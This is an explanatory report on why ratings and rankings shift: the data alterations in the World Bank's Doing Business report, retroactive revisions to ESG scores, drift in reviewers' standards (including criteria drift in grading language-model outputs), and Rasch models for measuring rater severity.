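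China ranked 85th in the final draft of the 2018 edition, seven places lower than the year before. Senior staff first considered changing the method, for example by counting Hong Kong's data as part of China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. They dropped these ideas, and the report's managers instead altered three of China's data points. One alteration gave China more credit for a law, and was easy to defend because experts disagreed about that law. The three alterations raised China's score by less than one point, enough to return it to 78th.

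For the 2020 edition, staff improved Saudi Arabia's data so that it would overtake Jordan on a list of top reformers. Because the United Arab Emirates had a similar tax system, they changed its data too, which did not affect its rank. They also withheld credit for some of Azerbaijan's reforms, which lowered its score by nearly two points. Machen and colleagues attributed the changes to China's data to pressure from the Bank's leadership. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, rejected the findings about her own role. The World Bank (2021) ended the Doing Business report in September 2021.

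These findings do not contradict the 2018 audit, which covered earlier editions, or show that the method changes affecting Chile were dishonest. In one instance, though, a manager brought forward a new method for scoring the protection of minority shareholders after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. He maintained that the new method was more accurate, but even if it was, he chose when to apply it knowing how it would change the score.

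Recalculating the ratings with a constant method would not have exposed the altered data, because both versions would have used the same false figures. An investigator has to check the original survey responses and the records of who changed what.

### Company scores that changed after publication

Investors use sustainability scores to compare how companies handle environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. For *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) downloaded scores from Refinitiv, a large provider, in September 2018 and again in September 2020. Both downloads covered 2011 to 2017, and 29,828 company-year pairs appeared in both.

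Refinitiv changed its formula in April 2020 and applied the new version to past years. The new version weighted criteria differently in different industries and gave companies zero on yes-or-no questions they had not answered, where the old one gave half marks. The median overall score fell by 18%, and the median environmental score by 44%. Because the scores are percentile ranks, some of this may reflect a change in the group of companies compared. But the order also changed, and only 70% of cases in the top tenth were there in both versions, which matters to a fund that buys the top tenth.

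The revision also changed whether companies with better scores appeared to earn higher stock returns later, a relationship many studies had examined. The average of the environmental and social scores had practically no relationship with later returns in the original data, but in the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. Investors could not have earned that difference by following the scores available at the time.

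Berg and colleagues argue that Refinitiv had a commercial reason to strengthen the relationship between its scores and stock returns, since investors prefer ratings that predict returns. They found that companies with higher returns in a given year tended to have better environmental and social scores for that year after the rewriting. This is suggestive but does not establish intent. Refinitiv had announced the new formula and said that it wanted to encourage disclosure. A rule that rewards disclosure could produce the same pattern if companies that disclosed more also happened to have higher returns.

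Refinitiv continued to make smaller revisions without announcing them. Between two downloads six weeks apart in early 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, although Refinitiv had changed the raw data in only 6% of cases. Most of the score changes came from how it combined the data.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Rating providers often disagree about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) mapped several raters' methods onto a common set of categories and split the disagreement into three parts. Differences in how raters measure the same category contributed 56%, and differences in which categories they include contributed 38%. Differences in weights contributed only 6%.

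The small share for weights is consistent with the swap between Canada and South Korea, because a change too small to matter for most scores can still reorder two close cases. The share is also small partly because a rater who leaves out a category in effect gives it a weight of zero, but the split counts this as scope. The shares describe disagreement between raters, so they cannot be assumed to apply to changes between one rater's rounds.

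Agreeing on weights would probably settle little while raters measure the same thing differently. Part of the measurement problem is the "rater effect", in which a rater's overall view of a company influences its scores in individual categories. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings because doing so would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate.

### Remedies and their limits

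When organisers change a formula, they can publish results under both the old and new versions, as the World Bank did for the year before each major revision. But Morck and Shou point out that one year of overlap doesn't make scores from well before the change comparable with scores from well after it. Connecting them requires a splice like the one for India, which assumes that the gap measured in one year applies to all the others.

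Recalculating every past round under the new formula avoids splicing old and new scores together, if the old raw data exist. The World Bank did this when it added equal treatment of women to its measure of starting a business, but not when it made similar additions for registering property and enforcing contracts. Recalculation also replaces the scores that people used at the time. Unless the organisers keep the old versions, nobody can reproduce earlier studies or check what an investor could have known. In January 2021, Refinitiv began to offer its scores as they originally stood, as an additional subscription.

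Morck and Shou proposed adding a second, stable index built only from components that had not changed. It would have been comparable across all years but narrower. It could not have included trade across borders, for example, because the Bank had completely rewritten that topic in 2016.

An index maker can also test how far a ranking depends on the weights. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lets users choose their own weights in its Better Life Index. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) looks for the weights that would give a country its best possible rank in that index. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* uses a method that ranks countries under many sets of weights and reports how often each country takes each place.

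For the two laboratories above, if every weight for policy from 0 to 1 is equally likely, A comes first in 57% of cases. If testing must count at least as much as policy, A comes first in only 14%. Varying the weights can show that A's lead is fragile, but somebody still has to decide which weights are reasonable. It also doesn't check the criterion scores themselves. If the reviewers' 6 for testing means something different from their 6 a year earlier, the same error goes into the ranking whenever testing has any weight.

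## How reviewers' own standards move as they judge

The same reviewer's score of 6 can come to mean something different even when the organisers leave the criteria, weights and formula alone. Reviewers often discover what they want only when they see the work. With practice they tend to score more generously, and they may avoid low scores that would hurt somebody. When serious faults become rare, they can start to object to milder ones, so they become stricter as the work improves.

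### Criteria that take shape during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They used it narrowly, for the changes that grading itself causes in a grader's criteria.

They were studying developers who build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A developer may have thousands of outputs, too many to read, and so relies on automatic checks. Some are short programs that, for example, count words. Others use a second language model to answer a yes-or-no question about the output. The results of either kind can differ from the developer's own judgement, so someone has to verify the checks too.

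The researchers built a tool for this called EvalGen. A language model reads the developer's instructions for the task and proposes criteria in plain English, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. Another model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that agree best with those marks. Finally, the developer sees what share of the bad outputs the checks catch and what share of the good ones they wrongly reject.

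Nine people with experience building such products each tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They worked with a set of 100 tweets. A language model had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each tweet and describe each entity in a sentence. It was not supposed to extract hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by marking an output as bad if any extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and was no longer sure what the ban on hashtags covered. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant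 said. One other participant did not want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave these two the same check, which looked for the symbol and so matched the grades of only one.

One of the two participants with the proper-noun rule twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to be consistent with earlier marks. Anyone whose standard changes partway through a pile of work has to choose between the old standard and the one they now think is right.

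Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs, because people need criteria to grade but discover what their criteria are by grading. The researchers doubt that their nine participants would have settled on a final list with more time. The participants were adapting their criteria to the behaviour of this particular model, and different outputs would have led to different criteria. The researchers compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep coming and the rules are never fully settled.

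The study is good evidence that experienced people revise their criteria in the first 40 minutes of a task someone else set, but weaker evidence that they would keep revising them indefinitely. To test that, the researchers would have had to bring the participants back for several more sessions with new outputs and count the revisions in each. They also did not measure whether the drift made grading stricter or more lenient overall. Relaxing "all" to "most" lets more outputs pass, while adding a criterion lets fewer pass.

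Within one round, a panel that relaxes a rule after 30 cases can mark those 30 again, as some of the participants did with their own early grades. This is much harder between rounds, because the organisers have already published the first set of scores.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) separated the criteria people set before seeing any work from those they set afterwards. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had worked with a dietitian or tutor. Each participant received three tasks for a language model, such as recommending a breakfast or giving a pupil an algebra hint. For each task, participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the instructions alone. They then read three models' answers for about 15 minutes and revised their criteria or added new ones. Five language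 models went through the same two stages.

All the groups wrote roughly as many criteria after reading the answers as before, but the content changed. The dietitians' first criteria drew on professional knowledge, such as a limit on added sugar, and none concerned layout or how easy the answer was to understand. After reading, they wrote an average of 4.2 criteria each on understandability and 1.4 on layout. One dietitian banned two diets by name because an answer had recommended them.

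The groups' criteria also became more alike, because everyone adopted features they saw in the answers. One answer opened by telling the user that a food product was a poor choice, and a dietitian then required answers to open with a verdict. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such cases are drift or overfitting, meaning a standard that fits the examples at hand too closely. The ban on the two diets corrected a fault the dietitian hadn't anticipated, whereas the rule about opening with a verdict turned the way one model answered into a requirement for all models. Similarly, if most companies publish safety reports in one format, a panel's reviewers may come to expect it and mark down an equally thorough report in a different format.

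Some of the new criteria may have had little to do with the answers. The researchers asked participants to refine or add criteria in the second stage, and no comparison group got the extra 15 minutes without anything to read. But a new criterion banning diets that had just appeared in an answer is hard to explain by extra time to think.

### Scores rise as judging gets easier

Reviewers who know exactly what they want may still become more generous with experience. In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* (2018), O'Connor and Cheema first analyzed 5,511 scores from *Dancing with the Stars*, an American television show in which judges score celebrities who dance with professional partners. The scores came from three judges who had been on the show since its first episode, and each judge's average rose over 20 seasons.

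The judges' scores may have risen because the dancing improved. The University of Virginia's *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time* describes how the researchers tried to rule this out. They found no upward trend in the scores of guest judges, who didn't have years of practice scoring the show. They also controlled for how long the professional partners had been on the show, and separately examined professionals who had danced in both the first ten seasons and the last ten, in case the show had begun to attract better ones. O'Connor adds that the show's audience shrank over the years, but viewers leave for many reasons, so this is poor evidence about the dancing. The guest judges are the most useful comparison, but they presumably gave far fewer scores, so the researchers could have missed a small trend.

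University instructors also gave higher grades the more often they had taught a course, and neither better students nor general grade inflation over the period explained the rise. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*, the average went from a B+ to an A- over about 20 offerings. On the usual American scale, that is about 0.4 of a grade point, or 0.02 per offering, which is too little to notice from one term to the next. Published accounts disagree about the sample size. The Association for Psychological Science gives 991 course sections, the University of Virginia 1,854 courses, and The Economist's *Judges and examiners get laxer with practice* 1,358 courses that the same lecturer had offered for at least three semesters.

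In an experiment that controlled for improvement, O'Connor and Cheema had 168 students rate ten short stories in random order, one a day over two weeks. The later stories were therefore no better on average than the earlier ones, yet the ratings rose. The students said that rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, but they did not think their ratings had become more favourable.

O'Connor and Cheema explain the rise in scores as misattribution. With practice, judges find cases easier to assess, and they take this ease as a sign that the cases are good. In a further online study, participants who felt rating become easier also gave higher scores, and a statistical analysis linked practice to higher scores through this feeling. That fits the explanation but does not prove it, because such an analysis cannot rule out something else that grows with practice, such as enjoyment.

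The effect also appears among trained examiners. *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, by Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, analyses the speaking test in Finland's national language certificates from 2009 to 2019, with 104 raters, 45 rating sessions and 59,899 examinees. Based on statistical estimates of each rater's severity, raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience.

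Keeping the same reviewers on a panel does not keep its standard fixed. Organisers like stable panels because new reviewers bring their own standards, but a stable panel's scores may rise too slowly to notice in any one round. If they then replace the whole panel, scores may drop back, making those rated seem to have got worse in a single year.

Putting the cases in random order makes judging fairer within each round, since nobody is systematically judged last, but it doesn't address the rise from round to round. O'Connor suggests telling reviewers about the effect and perhaps giving them an explicit standard.

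### Rare faults and wider categories

Reviewers can also become stricter without noticing, and tend to do so when there are fewer faults to find. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they call "prevalence-induced concept change", in seven experiments with 342 Harvard students (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018).

In the first experiment, 21 students each saw 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time for half a second, and pressed a key to say whether the dot was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the share started at half but fell in steps after the first 200 dots, reaching 6% by dot 351. The first group judged the last 200 dots just as it had judged the first 200. The second group's idea of blue widened as blue dots became rare, and it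 called more of the in-between dots blue at the end than at the start.

Levari and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect. They told some students beforehand that blue dots would definitely become less common. They told others to respond the same way if they saw a dot again, and promised some of these a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent participants. The effect remained in every group. By the researchers' statistical estimates, it was about 30% smaller with the bonus than in a group given no instruction, but larger with the instruction alone. Each of these groups had only about two dozen students, so the exact effect sizes mean little.

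Cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% in one step had much the same effect as reducing it gradually. When the researchers instead made blue dots more common, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue. Reviewers who see serious faults increasingly often might likewise become tolerant of minor ones, which would hide a decline in performance.

In the last experiment, which is the closest to expert review, 84 students played members of a committee that approves research on human subjects. Each approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which the researchers had sorted into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones using ratings from an earlier group of several hundred people. In one of the ambiguous proposals, the scientists would give participants a plant that causes itching, tell them it was a natural remedy for itching, and record their reaction. For half the students, the share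 of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students, but not the others, rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at first.

In an invented example, a committee receives 100 proposals in its first year, of which 30 are unethical, 30 ambiguous and 40 fine. It rejects all the unethical ones and a third of the ambiguous ones, 40 in total. A few years later, researchers behave better, and of 100 proposals only 5 are unethical, 30 are ambiguous and 65 are fine. Under the old standard the committee would reject 5 + 10 = 15. If it now rejects two-thirds of the ambiguous ones, it rejects 5 + 20 = 25. The rejection rate has fallen by 15 percentage points instead of 25, so the stricter standard hides two-fifths of the improvement. To hide all of it, the committee would have to reject every ambiguous proposal and 5 that are fine. Levari and colleagues found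 that judgments changed mainly for in-between cases, so this kind of shift is more likely to hide part of a large improvement than all of it.

Whether the change is a mistake depends on the concept. Levari and colleagues say that a shopper who finds fewer yellow bananas should start counting speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer who sees fewer violent crimes should not start counting jaywalking as assault. A safety panel that wants to raise its standard for companies once the worst practices have gone can write down the new standard and tell readers when it took effect.

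Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Lukas Roeseler reports two in a March 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that calls for new replications. He says he reproduced the results of the first dot experiment, but a student he supervised failed to replicate it with online participants. He gives no details of the failed attempt, so it is hard to judge how much weight to give it.

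A failed replication of a related experiment is better documented. In 2022, Devine and colleagues reported, from a sample of 419, that young women who saw more and more images of thin bodies became more likely to judge other bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, which re-runs published psychology experiments, repeated the study in 2024 with 201 women. The effect went in the expected direction but was about a seventh of the original size and not statistically significant. Clearer Thinking does not regard this as strong evidence against the effect. The bodies that participants were most likely to judge differently were slightly heavier than the original researchers had expected, and were among the images that became rare. The later trials therefore contained few of the images that could have shown a change, and a sample of 201 was probably too small to compensate.

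The laboratory task also differs from most expert reviews. The students judged hundreds of items in one sitting, saw each dot or face for half a second, and had no sample dot for comparison. They may have felt they should press both keys fairly often, although those who knew that blue dots would become rare had no reason to think so. A panel that judges eight companies a year has more time and can refer to written criteria. But it also has much longer to forget what it accepted last time, and nobody seems to have tested whether the effect builds up over yearly rounds.

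### The cost of giving a low score

Reviewers sometimes give high scores to work they know is mediocre, because a low score can harm the person who receives it and the reviewer may have to deal with the complaint. Filippas, Horton and Golden studied the consequences in *Reputation Inflation* (2022), using records from a large online labour market where employers give the freelancers they hire a public rating of up to five stars. The average rating rose over the years.

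They attribute the rise to a feedback loop. When the average rating is 4, a 4 does a freelancer no harm. Once most freelancers have a 5, a 4 puts a freelancer below average and may lead to less work. An employer who would once have given a 4 now gives a 5, which raises the average and makes the next 4 more harmful. This can happen without any employer changing their opinion of good work, because each only has to avoid harming a freelancer, given how other employers rate.

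Filippas, Horton and Golden could examine whether public ratings rose because freelancers got better at their jobs or because the bad ones left. The marketplace had started asking employers for private feedback on the same jobs, which it did not show to the freelancers. If work had been improving, the private ratings should have risen along with the public ones, but they did not. The private ratings started to climb when the marketplace later began showing future employers a summary of them, and better work would not explain that timing.

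Filippas, Horton and Golden also compared employers' star ratings with their written reviews. They trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the words, then applied it to later reviews. Stars rose by more than the text could account for, and the researchers attribute much of the increase to lower standards. For example, suppose that stars and predictions both average 4.0 at the start, and that some years later the stars average 4.8 while the model predicts 4.3. Warmer wording then accounts for 0.3 of the rise, and the other 0.5 is unexplained by the text. That 0.5 probably underestimates the inflation, because written reviews are also public and employers may have become kinder in them too.

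*Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (2022) reports an experiment that supports the idea that consequences make raters lenient. Some participants did a task as workers, and others, as supervisors, saw part of their output and rated it. The researchers varied whether a worker's pay depended on the rating, whether supervisors earned money for accuracy, and how precise their information was. Ratings were more lenient and less accurate when the worker's pay depended on them. This establishes a difference in level, but an effect of constant size would inflate every round equally without changing the trend. For scores to drift, the consequences of a low score have to become more serious, either through the loop in the labour market or because more people come to rely on the rating.

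An expert panel that scores companies may have less reason to be lenient than an employer rating one freelancer, because its members may gain standing by being tough and a company is harder to feel sorry for. But experts in a small field may hope to work with the companies they score, or need their cooperation to obtain evidence for the next round. Panels that review colleagues' work probably face pressures more like those on an employer rating a freelancer.

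### Direction, speed and remedies

| What changes the standard | Effect on scores | How fast in the studies | What might limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading shapes the criteria | Up or down | Within 40 minutes | Trial grading, then a second look at early cases |
| Judging gets easier | Up | Two weeks to ten years | Some new reviewers each round |
| Serious faults become rare | Down, for borderline work | Within a few hundred judgements | Old poor work mixed in with the new |
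| Low scores do harm | Up | Years | Scores that nobody can trace to a reviewer |

The speeds come from very different settings, and a yearly panel may not match any of them. The panel makes too few judgements in each round to resemble the dot experiment, but it could run for as long as the dance show.

When the work in a field is improving, practice and reluctance to do harm lead reviewers to give higher scores, while the disappearance of the worst work leads them to count more things as faults and judge the rest more harshly. These errors may cancel out, so the average score could track real improvement accurately even though both are present. They would still affect individual scores, since reluctance to do harm matters most for weak work and the broader idea of a fault matters most for borderline work.

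Telling reviewers to be careful is the easiest remedy and has the least evidence behind it. Students in the dot experiments changed their judgements despite knowing that blue dots would become rare, which counts against O'Connor's otherwise reasonable suggestion that awareness would help. An explicit standard with examples is more promising, because reviewers can compare new cases with old ones instead of with a memory. If standards shift because reviewers see clearly bad work less often, organisers could add some from earlier rounds, though Levari and colleagues did not test this.

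A panel that replaces many members each time, or lets them sit out a round, may avoid a slow rise in scores but get more erratic scores instead. In the Finnish test, raters who skipped sessions were more likely to become inconsistent, which Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou link to losing touch with the other raters. Replacing a few members at a time is a compromise that also lets the organisers compare newcomers with experienced reviewers on the same cases, much as O'Connor and Cheema did with the guest judges.

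Secrecy protects reviewers from the social consequences of giving a low score, but it also makes them less accountable, and a company that gets a bad score has good reason to ask who gave it and why. Experience in the labour market also suggests that reviewers stay frank in private only while little depends on their scores. A panel could ask its members for a private overall judgement alongside the published one and treat a gap between the two as a warning sign. Once it published the private scores or let them affect the grades, it should expect them to rise in the same way.

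## Measuring reviewers who become stricter or more lenient

Examination boards have long estimated how strict their examiners are, mainly so that candidates don't lose marks by getting a severe one. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989. A facet is anything that systematically affects a score, such as the person being rated, the criterion or the rater. Later versions let a rater's severity change over time, but they can detect the change only if cases were suitably assigned to raters.

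### The many-facet Rasch model

The model predicts odds. If a reviewer is three times as likely to give an essay a 4 as a 3, the odds of the higher score are 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, and its unit is the logit. At 0 logits the two scores are equally likely, and at 1 logit the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, gives the equation as

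ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that a reviewer gives a score of k on a criterion, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower score. θ is the ability of the person being rated, β is the difficulty of the criterion and α is the severity of the reviewer. The step term, τₖ, is how hard it is to get a k instead of a k − 1, and is the same for everyone being rated.

Suppose three reviewers rate an AI laboratory's testing as 1 (weak), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong). The laboratory's ability is 1 logit, the criterion's difficulty is 0.5, and the step terms are −0.5 for reaching a 2 and 0.5 for reaching a 3. For a reviewer with severity 0, the log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 1, and the log-odds of a 3 over a 2 are 1 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0. So a 2 is 2.7 times as likely as a 1, and a 3 is as likely as a 2. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, these ratios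 give the middle row of this table (percentages are rounded).

| Reviewer's severity | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 4% | 26% | 71% | 2.67 |
| 0 (average) | 16% | 42% | 42% | 2.27 |
| 1 (strict) | 42% | 42% | 16% | 1.73 |

The strict and lenient reviewers are equally far from the average in logits, but the strict reviewer's expected score is 0.54 below the average reviewer's and the lenient reviewer's is 0.40 above it. Leniency has less room to raise a score near the top of a scale, so the same drift in logits can look smaller in a panel's published averages when most cases already score well.

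After estimating the reviewers' severities, an analyst can use the model to calculate a fair score for each case, the score a reviewer of average severity would be expected to give. In the example, the laboratory's fair score is 2.27, even if only the strict reviewer marked it.

Severity estimates come from cases that several reviewers have marked. In Eckes's data from a German language test, Raters 13 and 03 marked the same 21 essays. They agreed on 5, and Rater 03 gave the higher level on the other 16. This suggests a difference in severity, because random errors would have gone in both directions. Rater 13 agreed with Rater 16 much more often, on 12 essays out of 20. But raters who agree are not necessarily accurate, according to the Council of Europe chapter, because two equally severe raters can agree with each other and both mark too low. Likewise, reviewers who all become more lenient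 together will continue to agree.

The basic model makes the strong assumptions that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater is equally severe towards everyone, although a reviewer might be harder on one company than on another. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes both assumptions, but its model has more parameters and therefore needs more data.

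### What the data must contain

To study repeated ratings, an analyst can give each reviewer a separate severity, αₜ, and each laboratory a separate ability, θₜ, in each round. The equation then contains the difference θₜ − αₜ. If every laboratory improves by one logit and every reviewer becomes one logit stricter, this difference stays the same, and so do all the probabilities in the table. Collecting more ratings within the second round therefore cannot show whether both changed or neither did.

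Even within a single round, the severity scale has no natural zero, so analysts usually set the reviewers' average severity to 0. This is harmless if they only want to compare laboratories within that round. If they do it separately for each round, however, they assume that the panels were equally strict on average, when whether they were is what the analysts wanted to find out. Any drift that the reviewers share then appears as a change in the laboratories instead of a change in severity.

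Comparing scores between rounds requires something that stays the same, and the simplest candidate is a reviewer who serves in both. Suppose reviewers P and Q mark the same companies in the first round, and Q is half a logit stricter than P. In the second round, R replaces P and is half a logit more lenient than Q. The same marks could arise in two ways. If Q's standard has not changed, R is exactly as strict as P was, the two panels are equally severe, and any change in the scores reflects a change in the companies. If Q has become half a logit stricter, R is also half a logit stricter than P was, so the whole panel is half a logit stricter and the companies have improved by half a logit more than the scores suggest.

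Returning reviewers can therefore connect two panels only if their own standards are known to have stayed the same. If Q had left too, nothing would have connected the panels. Turnover also weakens comparisons over longer periods. If Q connects the first two rounds, R the next two and so on, each connection adds its own error. If these errors are independent and each connection has a standard error of 0.3 logits, four connections in a row have a combined standard error of 0.3 × √4 = 0.6 logits.

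Anchor cases, which reviewer Q rates in both rounds on the same evidence, show more reliably whether Q has become stricter or more lenient. If Q rates enough of them lower the second time, Q has become stricter. A company that returns with new evidence is not an anchor case, even though its name appears in both rounds, because an analyst who treated it as unchanged would mistake its progress for leniency.

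Examination boards can check for drift over a few days of marking by handing out the essays in random order, so that Thursday's pile is on average as good as Monday's. If the marks then fall by more than chance would produce, the raters have probably become stricter. Organisers of a yearly rating cannot randomise across years, because next year's evidence doesn't exist when this year's panel meets.

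### Kinds of drift

A rater's severity is one of several things that can change over time. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) describes three pairs of effects. Primacy and recency concern differences between marks given early and late. In differential centrality and extremism, a rater uses the ends of the scale less or more over time. Practice and fatigue make a rater more or less accurate.

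These effects change the average score in different ways. A rater who grows stricter lowers it, but one who retreats to the middle of the scale may leave it unchanged. For example, five essays that deserve 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 might get 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, which still averages 3. The average hides the change, and a reader may conclude that the gap between the best and worst essays has narrowed. Fatigue mostly adds errors in both directions, but errors at the top of the scale can only lower a score, so a tired rater may underrate the best work.

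Wolfe and colleagues tested their detection methods on simulated data, where they knew which raters had drifted. The methods were useful for identifying raters with primacy, recency, centrality or extremism, especially when the effects were moderate or larger. They were worse at detecting practice and fatigue, where the chance of catching an affected rater exceeded 50% only for very large effects. False alarms stayed near the expected rate throughout. Practice and fatigue are probably harder to detect because they change a rater's accuracy, making errors smaller or larger without moving them in any one direction.

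### Making each severity depend on the last

Earlier models of severity drift estimated a rater's severity in each period as if it had nothing to do with the period before. In practice many raters are stable and others change gradually, so last month's severity is a good first guess at this month's. A newer Bayesian model builds this in. It assumes that

αₜ ~ Normal(αₜ₋₁, σ)

which means that a rater's severity in one period lies somewhere around its value in the previous period, and σ is the typical size of the step. Each rater has a separate σ. A value near 0 describes someone whose standard hardly moves, and a large one describes someone erratic.

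A simplified calculation shows how this affects the estimates. Suppose a reviewer's severity was 0 last round. This round's marks alone give an estimate of 0.6, with a standard error of 0.4 because there are few of them. The model in effect moves the estimate from 0 towards 0.6 by the fraction σ² / (σ² + 0.4²). If σ is 0.2, the fraction is 0.04 / 0.20, or a fifth, and the estimate is 0.12. If the reviewer had marked enough cases to reduce the standard error to 0.1, the fraction would be four-fifths and the estimate 0.48. With fewer marks, the estimate relies more on the assumption that standards change slowly.

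In simulations with 100 to 500 examinees and five or ten raters, linking the periods brought the estimated severities closer to the true ones in every setting. On a scale where raters' starting severities had a standard deviation of 1, the typical error fell by 0.08 when every rater marked every examinee and by 0.12 when only two raters marked each examinee. The larger improvement with fewer ratings is expected, because linking makes up for missing data. Estimates of the examinees' ability also improved, but less.

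The model was also tested on real essays. Ten raters marked 134 essays by Japanese university students over four days, a quarter of them each day, in an order randomised for each rater. Three more raters were told to drift, one by becoming stricter every day, one by becoming more lenient every day, and one by swinging back and forth. The model's estimates followed all three patterns. Of the ten ordinary raters, six were roughly stable, but four drifted noticeably within the four days. Two became stricter over the first two days, one became more lenient over the first three, and one changed from day to day.

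The analyst still has to choose a prior assumption about the size of σ, and this choice matters most when data are scarce. In the simulations, a prior that strongly favoured small steps flattened real changes, while a loose prior made stable raters look unstable. Linking the periods also doesn't remove the problem of shared drift. The essay trial worked because all the essays already existed and the raters saw them in random order. If each day's essays had come from a different year's students, the model might not have distinguished better students from more lenient raters.

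Mignemi and colleagues model other changes within a marking session. In their model, a mark can depend on the quality of the case the rater judged just before, as when an average essay looks poor after an excellent one. The rater's ability to distinguish good work from bad can also rise or fall smoothly through the session, for example through learning or fatigue.

### Evidence from examinations and classrooms

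Teachers and academics mark the essays that American secondary-school pupils write for the Advanced Placement (AP) examination in English literature. Only one reader rates each essay, so there are normally no shared essays from which to estimate readers' severity. In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) asked experienced readers to choose a set of benchmark essays and agree on a score for each. The researchers then distributed copies among the readers during the marking, so that they could put marks from readers with no other essays in common on one scale.

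Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, looked for two other kinds of drift in the 2002 examination. As the scoring went on, some raters became significantly more or less accurate, and others changed how they used the score categories. The study shows that trained raters can drift during one marking period, but not necessarily by much, because even a small change can be statistically significant when a rater marks many essays.

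Inconsistency may be a greater weakness in essay marking than drift in severity. Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996), in *Reliability of Advanced Placement Examinations*, concluded that inconsistency appeared to be a much greater problem than some raters being systematically stricter than others. Adjusting for severity does not correct the scores of a rater who is harsh on one essay and generous to the next.

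The Finnish speaking test described earlier had about 1,300 examinees per session, far more than any expert panel could review. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou also found that the size of the slight shift towards leniency depended on the type of experience a rater had. Years of service may therefore be a poor guide to how far a rater has drifted.

Rater drift is harder to measure in classroom observation, because both the teaching and the raters' standards can change during a study. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, separated the two using scores for 458 American middle-school teachers over two years, and found that the raters' standards drifted. A school district that compared only the average scores at the start and the end would have mistaken this drift for a change in teaching.

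In the most reassuring study, Palermo, Bunch and Ridge of Measurement Incorporated, a company that scores examinations, found that drift changed students' final scores by less than one point in total, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. They studied a test used in several American states in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and estimated leniency using responses that experts had already scored and that raters met during their ordinary marking. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable, and raters became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

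For an individual student, that is negligible. It is less clearly negligible for a trend in averages, which move much less than individual scores do. NAEP's average reading score for 17-year-olds, which is on a different, 500-point scale, rose by only four points between 1971 and 1984. The company was also evaluating its own scoring, though the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Why the size of drift varies

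The share of the final score that comes from human marks explains some of the difference. If human marks make up a fifth of the score and a machine scores the rest, a half-point drift in the human marks moves the total by a tenth of a point. In a classroom observation or an expert scorecard, human marks may make up the entire score.

The number of raters matters too, if they drift independently. If each rater's severity typically moves by 0.4 points in a random direction, the average of 100 raters moves by about 0.4 / √100 = 0.04, and the average of five by 0.18. If they all move in the same direction, adding raters doesn't help. A shared cause, such as a change in what a profession considers good practice, can therefore affect the trend more than larger differences between individuals.

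Large testing programmes can also catch drift during marking. A supervisor who sees that a rater has scored several benchmark responses too low can retrain the rater the same day. Drift is easier to catch in the marking of mathematics answers, where the scoring guide may list the acceptable steps, than in ratings of lesson quality or a company's safety culture. Drift in those ratings is probably also larger, because reviewers have more freedom to interpret the criteria.

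### Small panels of experts

A typical expert panel might have six reviewers who each rate the same eight companies once a year. This design works well within a round because a strict reviewer lowers every company's average by roughly the same amount, which hardly affects their order. The panel therefore has little need for the Rasch model's usual use, adjusting scores when candidates have different raters. It needs to compare ratings between years, and using the model for that requires anchor cases, which such panels rarely have.

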